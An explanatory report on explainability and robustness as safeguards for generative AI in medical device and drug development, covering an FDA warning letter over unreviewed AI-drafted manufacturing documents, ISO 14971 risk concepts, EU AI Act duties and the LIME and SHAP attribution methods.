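# Explainability and Robustness as Safeguards for Generative AI in Regulated Product Development

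## Where generative AI enters the making of regulated products

Generative AI models are trained on large amounts of data and produce new text, images or other content. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text. Companies that make medical devices, medicines and other regulated products use these models to draft documents the law requires them to keep, and as components of the products themselves. Mistakes in either use can reach patients. Regulators and standards bodies name explainability and robustness among the safeguards. A system is explainable if its makers can present the important factors behind an output in a way people can understand, and robust if its performance stays within stated limits when inputs or conditions vary.

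### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, whose plant it had inspected for three days in October 2025. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), includes a separate passage on AI. The firm had told FDA investigators that it used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with a language model, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out what a product must contain, how staff must work, and how they make and record each batch.

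Purolea had not reviewed them. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), the US rule that makes a drug manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which 21 CFR 211.100 requires. Process validation is documented evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

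A careful reader might have caught errors in the agents' documents, but probably not the missing process validation, because noticing that kind of gap requires already knowing the rule.

The letter is weak evidence about AI in particular. The investigators also saw insects and filth in the plant, and the firm had released batches without microbiological tests and used ingredients it had not properly tested. A company with these problems might have skipped process validation no matter who drafted its procedures. The FDA quotes no false statement from the agents' documents and reports no injured patient. Trade outlets also disagree on how new the case is. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes it as the first, while NutraIngredients, in *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), counts it as the fourth such letter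 to mention AI.

The FDA did not forbid Purolea from using AI in drug manufacturing. The company has stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever an agent produces. An attorney whom Eglovitch interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not read the warning letter as a sign that the agency opposes AI. European regulators have proposed stricter rules in draft Annex 22, which would keep generative models out of critical manufacturing tasks.

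### A tool in development, or a part of the product

Purolea used generative AI as a tool to write documents that it followed in making drugs, and its customers never dealt with the model directly. In other products the model is a component, and its output goes straight to a clinician or patient. FDA slides on generative AI give the example of a device that drafts a radiology report from a chest X-ray. Few such products have reached US patients so far. Innolitics, a consultancy, describes two of them. UpDoc, which has FDA clearance, uses a voice agent that talks to patients in a limited role. Unpacked does more substantial clinical work under a pilot scheme in which the FDA does not enforce some of its rules. MedTech Dive reported that the agency's device centre asked in August 2026 for comments on how to keep such devices safe.

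The same mistake can enter during development or arise in the finished product. Suppose a model gives 100 millilitres an hour as the highest safe rate for an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a vein, when the correct rate is 10. If the model was drafting the pump's specification, the wrong number stays in a document for months, and reviewers, test engineers and clinical advisers all have a chance to catch it. If they miss it, every pump is made with the wrong limit. If the model is part of the pump's software and answers a nurse's question at the bedside, nobody at the manufacturer sees the answer before the nurse does. The error may affect only one patient and never recur in the same form, which makes it hard to find afterwards.

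The safeguards therefore have to apply at different points. If generative AI is used as a drafting tool, the maker can check a fixed text before anything depends on it. If it is a component of the product, it keeps producing new text after the last factory check, so the maker has to build in limits on that text beforehand. The two roles can also overlap in one firm, as when engineers use a language model to write the tests for a device that contains another one.

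### From intended use to monitoring

Generated text can enter at nearly every step of regulated development, which begins with the product's intended use. ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines this as the use for which the product is intended according to the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information. It typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the users and the setting. A pump for adults in intensive care and a pump for infants at home have different intended uses, even if the hardware is the same. A general-purpose language model has no medical intended use. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines how a provider can adapt such a model to one medical task under EU device law and then make claims about its safety there.

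Requirements turn the intended use into statements that engineers can test, such as "the pump shall never deliver more than 10 millilitres an hour". The maker also keeps a risk file, which lists what could go wrong and what the design does about it. Verification shows that the pump meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it serves its intended use, for example by having nurses use it in a realistic ward.

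The wrong limit of 100 shows why makers need both verification and validation. The pump would pass verification because the engineers would test it against the number in the document. Validation is more likely to expose the error, if someone in the trial knows what the rate should be.

After validation, an authorized person signs the release. In drug manufacturing, the quality unit does this for each batch. Under change control, the maker then records every change to the tested system and decides which tests to repeat. The maker also has to monitor the product in use. In the UK, manufacturers must run post-market surveillance and report safety incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), as its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains. Medicines follow their own version of this sequence, with clinical trials and process validation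 replacing much of the engineering.

MedTech Intelligence's *Why Gen AI is a Win for MedTech*, an industry viewpoint, describes where developers find generative AI useful. Early on, a model turns transcripts of meetings or customer interviews into a list of user needs. Later, it turns a plain description of a system into architecture and design documents, and writes test cases linked to the requirements. The article argues that device development suits AI drafting unusually well because standards such as IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, already prescribe formal reviews. This is a fair point about firms that hold the reviews, but it is weaker where one model writes both a requirement and its test, since a misreading in the requirement can carry over into the test, which then passes.

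*Ethics and regulation of generative AI in medical device development* (Phillips, McColl and Duncan, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to examine how generative AI affects a device maker. It follows what goes into and comes out of generative AI tools during product development. The paper identifies risks in most areas of the business, particularly where work depends on traceability (being able to follow each requirement back to its source and forward to its test result) and reproducibility (getting the same answer when the work is repeated). Generated text can make both harder to achieve, because it may carry no record of where its content came from and a second run may change its wording or substance. The paper gathers the risks into an ethical framework for UK firms that weighs the needs of the business, its employees, its customers and the regulator. Because the case is hypothetical, it can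 show where errors might occur but not how often they do.

Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, look further ahead, to systems that design physical products with little human involvement. Their technical risks are:

- errors and poor design choices;
- a gap between what the engineers meant and what the system optimised for, especially where a requirement seemed too obvious to write down;
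- designs that lose touch with users or ignore the wider setting;
- manipulation, for instance through instructions hidden in a component's name;
- agents with more permissions than they need.

They add a longer list of social risks, including blurred accountability, leaks of confidential data, lost jobs and dependence on a few vendors. They also argue that as these systems make fewer errors, people will probably check them less, so each remaining error is more likely to get through review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also makes errors more likely to be missed.

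In response, Göpfert and colleagues propose eight principles in four pairs: human control and human accountability; explainable design and tested design; a narrowly constrained task and sandboxed systems; and alignment with human intentions and attention to the whole context. Explainable design means that the responsible engineers must understand a product such as a pump well enough to judge its safety, even if they cannot understand the model that designed it. The principle is paired with testing because human understanding is also fallible. Göpfert and colleagues also want the setting of a task, its execution and its validation kept separate, so that a system never checks its own designs. This would rule out having one model write both a requirement and its test. They base the scheme on their own judgement and call for empirical work to confirm or refute it.

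### How a language model produces text, and how it fails

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. This drawing is called sampling. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

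*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *T* is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Take the sentence "The highest safe rate in millilitres an hour is" and suppose that only three continuations are possible, with made-up scores:

| Next token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
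|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token every time. This makes the output more repeatable, though not always identical, because small rounding differences on the vendor's computers can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. It does not make the output more accurate; if the model had given "100" the highest score, a temperature of zero would produce the wrong rate on almost every run. Some hosted models do not let the customer change the temperature.

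A language model's training favours continuations that are likely given the training text. These are often true, but nothing in the procedure checks them against the facts. The UK regulator, the MHRA, attributes invented content, known as hallucination, to this way of generating text in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, its report on a February 2025 workshop on LLMs in medical devices. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read as fluently as the true sentences around them.

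Omission is the reverse fault, in which the text leaves out something the reader needed. Purolea's missing process validation is an example, if the firm's account is right. Some workshop participants thought an omission could do at least as much harm as a hallucination when the clinician cannot tell that anything is missing.

Sampling also means the same question can get different answers on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the model will pass it again. The scores depend on all of the preceding text, so rewording a question can change the answer too. A nurse who asks for the "top rate" may get a different number than one who asks for the "maximum safe rate", though both want the same thing.

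The last failure comes from outside the product. Many firms rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that an outside vendor hosts. If the vendor updates the model without notice, the firm's test results apply to a version it no longer uses. Change control doesn't help, because it begins only when somebody knows of a change. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* therefore lists as one of its priorities a minimum standard for logs, covering the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version. With such a log, an investigator could at least establish which model and settings produced a particular answer.

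### Hazard, harm and the order of controls

Device makers use the terms defined in ISO 14971 to decide what to do about failures like these. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one. In the bedside example, the hazard is the false rate on the screen. The hazardous situation arises when a nurse sets an attached patient's pump to that rate, and the harm is the resulting overdose.

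Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* divides the probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. In a hypothetical case, the model gives a dangerous rate once in 1,000 answers and nurses overlook one in five of these errors, so the hazardous situation arises once in 5,000 answers. If one in ten of those situations injures a patient, the harm occurs once in 50,000 answers.

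The first two figures in this multiplication are hard to obtain for a generative component. The error rate depends on what people ask and how they phrase it, and the maker cannot list every question in advance. How often users notice an error is just as uncertain, and participants in the MHRA workshop complained that current risk frameworks leave it out.

A risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Trevino explains in a guide to the standard that device makers must first consider inherently safe design, then protective measures where safe design is not feasible, and finally information for users. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives examples: a device without allergenic substances cannot set off an allergy, a suspension built for eight times the load will rarely break, and a pop-up can warn a doctor that two prescribed drugs reinforce each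 other.

For the pump, safe design could mean that the language model never produces the rate, and ordinary software reads it from an approved table. A protective measure would be a separate check that blocks any rate above 10. Information would be an on-screen instruction for the nurse to confirm the rate, or an explanation of where it came from. Such an explanation ranks near the bottom of the order because it reduces risk only if the nurse reads it, understands it and acts on it. Most robustness measures rank higher because they reduce how often the wrong rate appears or stop it from reaching the pump. An explanation can also rank higher if it helps an engineer find and remove a fault before release, because it then improves the design itself.

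ISO 14971 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer, who must set objective criteria for it and monitor whether the controls work. A separate clause covers risks that the controls themselves create. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from UK clinical guidelines, provides an example of such a risk. AutoMedica built it to answer only from those guidelines and to decline when they contained nothing relevant. In results the MHRA published, SmartGuideline gave no seriously misleading answers in 333 tests, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without these restrictions, gave 6 in 80. But SmartGuideline wrongly reported in 35 of its 333 tests that it lacked the information to answer, which GPT-4o never did. AutoMedica later revised the tool to reduce that number.

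## What laws and standards mean by explainability and robustness

A manufacturer that lists explainability or robustness as a risk control in its risk file has to verify the control's effect, so it needs to know what the term means. Technical standards define both terms, but the EU's AI Act sets legal duties that depend on them without defining either.

### Explainability and its neighbours

The definition closest to a device maker's work comes from BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a British and American standard that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to the MHRA's report on its March 2025 workshop, the standard treats an AI system as explainable if it can present the important factors behind a decision in a way people understand. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, has almost the same definition. It adds in a note that an explanation answers "why?" and need not show that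 the decision was the best one, so even a wrong decision can be explained well.

Suppose the infusion pump's built-in assistant gives a nurse the wrong rate, 100 instead of 10. A good explanation might be that the model used a table for adults because the question did not mention that the patient was an infant. The nurse could act on that explanation if it were true. But a model can also produce a fluent explanation unrelated to how it reached the number. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful, and it does not meet the definition, which requires factors that influenced the decision.

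People often mix up explainability with three other terms, which answer different questions:

| Term | Question it answers | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Why did the system give this output? | It used the adult table because the question did not mention an infant |
| Transparency | What does the maker disclose about the system? | The manual states the purpose, the test results and the known limits |
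| Interpretability | Can a person follow the system's workings? | Yes for a fixed table of approved rates, no for a large language model |
| Traceability | Which sources did the output come from? | A certain page of the dosing manual, through a certain model version |

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. The pump's maker could publish its training data and test results in full and still be unable to explain why the assistant answered 100. The FDA's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes conventional medical AI models as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. Generative products may not be reproducible either, since their makers can design them to give different outputs for the same input.

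The vocabulary is not settled. Participants in the MHRA workshop used "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how the model works, as in the table. But the AI Act requires that users can "interpret" an output, which means reading it correctly.

BS/AAMI 34971 also calls for manufacturers to include feature weightings where possible, which are numbers showing how much each input counted. In the MHRA's example, a model that makes a prediction from body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure should show how much weight it gives each. But a language model's input may run to thousands of tokens, and a nurse would learn very little from a weight for each one.

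When a system is too opaque to explain fully, the standard calls for a justification and appropriate mitigations. The pump's maker could record that it cannot fully explain the assistant's answers and rely instead on a separate check that blocks any rate above 10. The two safeguards are therefore partial substitutes, because a maker that can explain less has to do more to show that the system stays within its limits.

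ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods makers can use to meet the explainability aims of different groups over an AI system's life. It is a technical specification, a type of document that standards bodies use for subjects still in development, and it does not set a level of explainability that a medical device must reach.

### What each audience needs

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its outputs, for instance that the pump assistant relies mainly on the drug's name and the patient's weight. A local explanation covers one output, such as the answer of 100 for this infant. Participants in the March 2025 workshop, who came from the health service, government, universities and industry, thought global explanations were most useful to regulators and policymakers, and local ones to clinicians and other users.

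They agreed that no single explanation would suit everyone. Developers need to understand a fault well enough to repair it, and may find the model opaque too. Regulators want proof that the system is safe and works as it should. Clinicians have to judge whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice. Most patients have little interest in the technical details, but to give informed consent they need a readable account of how a decision about their health was made. For the pump, an engineer would want the exact prompt and the table the software retrieved, while the infant's parents would want to know who checked the rate.

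The amount of detail in an explanation matters as much as the kind. Participants warned that too much can overload users and lower their confidence, and that too little can lead to blind trust. They favoured screens that show a summary and let the user open further detail. One argument was that a little knowledge of AI can make users overconfident, so makers should design for people with minimal expertise. Participants also wanted systems to show what they had left out. For example, a clinician who sees that the assistant lacked the patient's kidney results can look them up. An explanation that listed only the factors the model used would hide the gap.

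Some makers already publish explainability statements, which are plain written descriptions of how a system reaches its decisions. The developers of OncoFlow, a cancer treatment tool used as the workshop's case study, wrote one. Participants found that current statements often contain too little about how users will read and use the information, and suggested that the MHRA endorse a standard template.

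The MHRA's report leaves unresolved whether making a model explainable reduces its performance. Academic participants described a tension between the two, but the agency had earlier called it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Both views can be right for different tasks. With a few measurements such as cholesterol and blood pressure, a simple model may predict as well as a complex one. No existing simple, readable model can answer open questions in free text, so a maker that wants this function has to accept an opaque model. The agency also found in its earlier work that explanation methods often add another layer to interpret without showing how the model works, which can itself cause human error.

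These are informed opinions, and the MHRA presents the report as an overview of findings, not as formal policy. The participants called for careful tests of explanation tools with their intended users.

### Robustness and its four parts

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No real system could meet that literally. The workable version asks only for performance within stated limits, so the maker has to set both the limits and the range of variation they cover. For the pump assistant, this variation takes four forms:

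- Repeatability: a nurse asks the same question twice and gets the same answer, or an equivalent one.
- Tolerance of small input changes: the answer stays correct when the nurse writes "top rate" instead of "maximum safe rate", or misspells the drug.
- Performance under distribution shift: the assistant still works when a hospital uses it on a ward, or with drugs, that were rare or absent in the maker's tests.
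- Resistance to deliberate attack: the assistant ignores a false instruction that someone has hidden in a document it reads.

Each kind of robustness needs its own evidence. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more repeatable but does not help it handle an unfamiliar ward. A test with random spelling mistakes shows how the model handles typing errors by tired nurses, but it shows little about how the model would handle an attacker who searches for wording that makes it fail.

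Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a given set of inputs, while robustness concerns how well that share holds up when the inputs change. Suppose one model answers 99% of rate questions correctly in their standard wording and 90% after rewording, while a second model scores 97% and 96%. The first model is more accurate on the standard questions, but only the second passes if the maker requires at least 95% with both wordings.

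The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current generative AI. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region. A typical property is that the output *f* stays the same for all inputs *x*′ close to a given input *x*:

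*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and *ε* is the largest change the maker wants to cover. For an X-ray, the distance can be the largest change in any pixel's brightness, and a proof then covers every image in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than *ε*.

Text does not fit this scheme well, because a distance that counts characters would group the wrong questions together. Changing "10 kg" to "100 kg" adds one character and should change the answer, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning the same. Makers of language-based products therefore have to decide which questions are equivalent before they can test whether the answers agree, and that decision is partly a clinical judgement.

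### Guidance for device makers

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, has published ten principles of good machine learning practice. In the summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, several principles bear on explainability or robustness. Under the principle on human-AI teams, which mentions interpretability, makers should assess the performance of the person and the model together. Another requires clear information for users about the model's performance and limits. For robustness, the principles call for representative data, test sets independent of the training data, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring for a decline in performance as the data change. The principles help makers choose evidence but do not specify how much is enough.

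The UK government's approach to AI includes "safety, security and robustness" and "appropriate transparency and explainability" among its five principles for regulators. In 2024 the MHRA judged that existing device law already matched these principles well. For explainability, it cited the rules on usability, labelling and user information, which should include how the device works. As the table above defines the terms, these rules mostly concern transparency. A manufacturer could meet them with a good manual without having an explanation for any single output.

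### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its most detailed design duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the pump's maker tested the assistant only with questions about adults, it would have to tell a children's hospital that results there may differ.

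Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the system has no such capabilities, the maker has nothing to describe, and the article contains no separate duty to explain each output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to several clauses of the article. These techniques are one way to meet those clauses, but the maker must still show that deployers can use the output properly.

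The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. The maker has to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual may not be enough, because the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a nurse who knows about the bias may still accept a wrong rate.

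*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from contact with people. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its maker has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later ones. The article treats manipulated training data and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail, as cybersecurity issues, so a maker who tests only what the article labels robustness would miss deliberate attacks.

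Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, lists documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A maker can use it to see which documents to prepare, but still has to choose and defend the thresholds.

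A firm that rents its foundation model cannot supply all this alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. It also makes breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. This gives a small device company some leverage over a large vendor, but the agreement only has to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and it cannot provide an explanation for outputs that nobody can explain.

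The only right to an explanation in these provisions belongs to people affected by a decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* text entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. Most medical devices are classed as high-risk by another route, so Article 86 doesn't give their patients a right to an explanation. Emergency patient triage systems are an exception because Annex III lists them.

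Where the right does apply, a hospital might satisfy it by stating that software ranked the patient as less urgent and that a nurse confirmed the ranking. The article does not mention the model's inner workings. AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

### When the duties begin, and which devices they cover

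According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Articles 13 to 15. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists these duties as applying from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices.

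The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and the general application date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is hard to see which decisions the right could apply to before then.

An AI system in a medical device counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of the device, or is itself the device, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* therefore puts most AI-enabled devices under the August 2028 date. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. A pump assistant that only helps nurses find a menu would no longer qualify, but one that states the highest safe rate would, because its failure endangers health. Articles 13 to 15 would not normally apply to a language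 model that drafts the pump's specification at the factory, however serious its mistakes, because the model is neither a device nor a component of one and Annex III does not list such work. In medicines, draft Annex 22 would close part of that gap.

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rule is hard to apply to a generative product, because replacing the foundation model could alter every answer while the pump looks exactly the same. The maker would have to judge whether that is a significant change.

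Some of the duties may also shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. A larger change is under negotiation for medical devices, which are in Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies directly. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into device law during the Omnibus talks, but the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise device law would move devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

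Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, thinks less is at stake because device law would have absorbed the same requirements after a move to Section B. Whether that happens depends on the further act. The Omnibus did move machinery, and the legislators obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's device proposal. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026. The Council also has to agree.

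Makers lack the harmonised standards that should make "appropriate level" testable. Once the EU's Official Journal lists these European standards, products that meet them are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament and Council named the delay in these standards among the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. They also told the Commission to request standards that would cover the AI Act and product laws together. The ISO/IEC documents can help a maker plan its tests, but following them does not by itself create that legal presumption.

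### Aviation as a contrast

Civil aviation is already in Section B, so it gives some idea of what the device proposal would mean. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but the requirements do not bind aircraft makers directly. The Omnibus extended the Commission's duty to further parts of aviation law. The technical detail comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which in 2024 issued a concept paper on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into formal specifications.

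EASA's definition of explainability covers the level of detail and the timing of the information. It distinguishes what a crew needs during a flight from what engineers and accident investigators need before and afterwards. BS/AAMI 34971's definition does not mention time, although a nurse with a deteriorating patient is under much the same time pressure as a pilot. An explanation that takes five minutes to read may be useful to an engineer but too slow for the nurse.

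On robustness, EASA replaces "any circumstances" with foreseeable conditions, and distinguishes stability under small input changes from performance in adverse conditions. Applicants first describe the conditions in which the system will operate, which limits the range of their tests. These conditions are harder to describe for a general language model, because users can type anything. A device maker could describe them more fully by limiting the assistant to a fixed list of drugs and questions.

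### Hard cases

A model that answers "100" to every question about the pump's rate will give the same answer when the question is reworded, when it is used in a new ward, or when someone attacks it. If robustness only meant maintaining a level of performance, this model would qualify, because its performance stays at zero. Stated limits prevent this, since a maker that requires 99% correct answers across the intended range of questions would reject the model. The model would pass tests that only compare its answers with each other, so a robustness test also needs an answer key.

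Suppose the assistant replies "no more than 10 millilitres an hour" in the morning and "the upper limit is 10 ml/h" in the afternoon. A test that compares the texts letter by letter would report a failure, yet the nurse would set the same rate both times. The model is repeatable in the sense that matters here, provided the maker decided in advance what makes two answers equivalent. For this question, the number, the unit and the patient group would all have to match. Some small changes in wording do alter the decision. "Usually no more than 10" implies that exceptions are allowed, and an answer that omits "for infants" could mislead the next reader. The intended use also matters, because a drafting tool that words the same requirement in two ways may confuse the engineers who have to test that requirement, even if both versions are correct.

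The remaining case is a system that logs everything, including each answer and the documents the model retrieved, but doesn't explain its answers. This is excellent traceability, but Article 13 deals with logs in a different clause from information that explains an output. An investigator can establish from the log that the assistant answered 100 on a certain day after it retrieved the adult table, but not whether the table caused the answer, because the model might have produced the same number without it. If the vendor still offers that version of the model, the investigator can use the log to test this by running the question many times with the table and many times without it, and comparing how often 100 appears.

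## Feature attribution: scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution extends the with-and-without test of the adult dosing table to every part of an input. A feature is any part the tester chooses to remove or change, such as a word, a sentence or a laboratory value, and each feature gets a score for its contribution to one output. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, both named in draft Annex 22. They were designed for models that return a number, such as the probability of a disease, so they need some adaptation for models that write text.

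### LIME fits a simple model around one answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Suppose a classifier reads a clinical note and returns a 90% probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. LIME explains that number in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the note, each with a random selection of words removed.
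2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it returns.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original note.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words present in each copy.

A word's coefficient in the linear model is its score. In symbols, LIME looks for

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

where *f* is the classifier, *g* a candidate simple model, and *L* the error that *g* makes on the altered copies, weighted by their closeness *π*ₓ to the original input *x*. The term *Ω* penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words that an explanation may use.

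Their best example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts had the same headers, so this fault did not lower the measured accuracy. A device maker could use LIME to find out whether a diagnostic model relies on a hospital's letterhead, and remove that dependence before release.

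Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. A linear model may fit badly even close to the original input, although the software can measure and report the misfit. The choice of features also restricts what an explanation can express. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers every patch.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

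LIME's inventors chose its closeness weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with weights derived from game theory and called the result SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing a team's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the features are the team and the model's output is the earnings:

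*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φ*ᵢ is the score of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other features. The first bracket weights each subset by the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the model's output *v* when feature *i* is added to *S*. The score is therefore the average change that feature *i* makes to the output when features are added one at a time in random order.

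Take an invented note with two phrases that matter, A ("high fever") and B ("low blood pressure"). The classifier's probability of sepsis is 0.10 with neither phrase, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.90 with both. If A arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. If it arrives after B, it raises it from 0.40 to 0.90. The two scores are:

*φ*(A) = ½ × [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.40)] = 0.45

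*φ*(B) = ½ × [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.50)] = 0.35

The two scores add up to 0.80, the difference between the model's outputs for the full note and for the note with neither phrase. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature scores zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties.

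LIME comes close in this example. If it gives the four versions of the note equal weight, its linear model also has coefficients of 0.45 and 0.35, but it predicts 0.875 for the full note, whereas the classifier returned 0.90. Kernel SHAP, the variant of SHAP that works on any model, also fits a linear model, but its weights force that model to match the classifier exactly for the full input and the empty one.

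### The replacement text can reverse the ranking

The uniqueness proof takes the values *v*(*S*) as given, but someone still has to decide what the classifier reads when a phrase is "missing". Lundberg and Lee define the value as the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The software often estimates it by replacing the unknown features with values from other records, as if the features were independent. For text, a tester can delete the phrase, mask it or replace it with neutral words.

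Suppose the tester stops deleting phrases from the sepsis note and writes "temperature recorded" or "blood pressure recorded" instead. The classifier and the full note stay the same, but three of the four values change:

| | Missing phrases deleted | Neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both phrases | 0.90 | 0.90 |
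| **Score of A** | **0.45** | **0.10** |
| **Score of B** | **0.35** | **0.50** |

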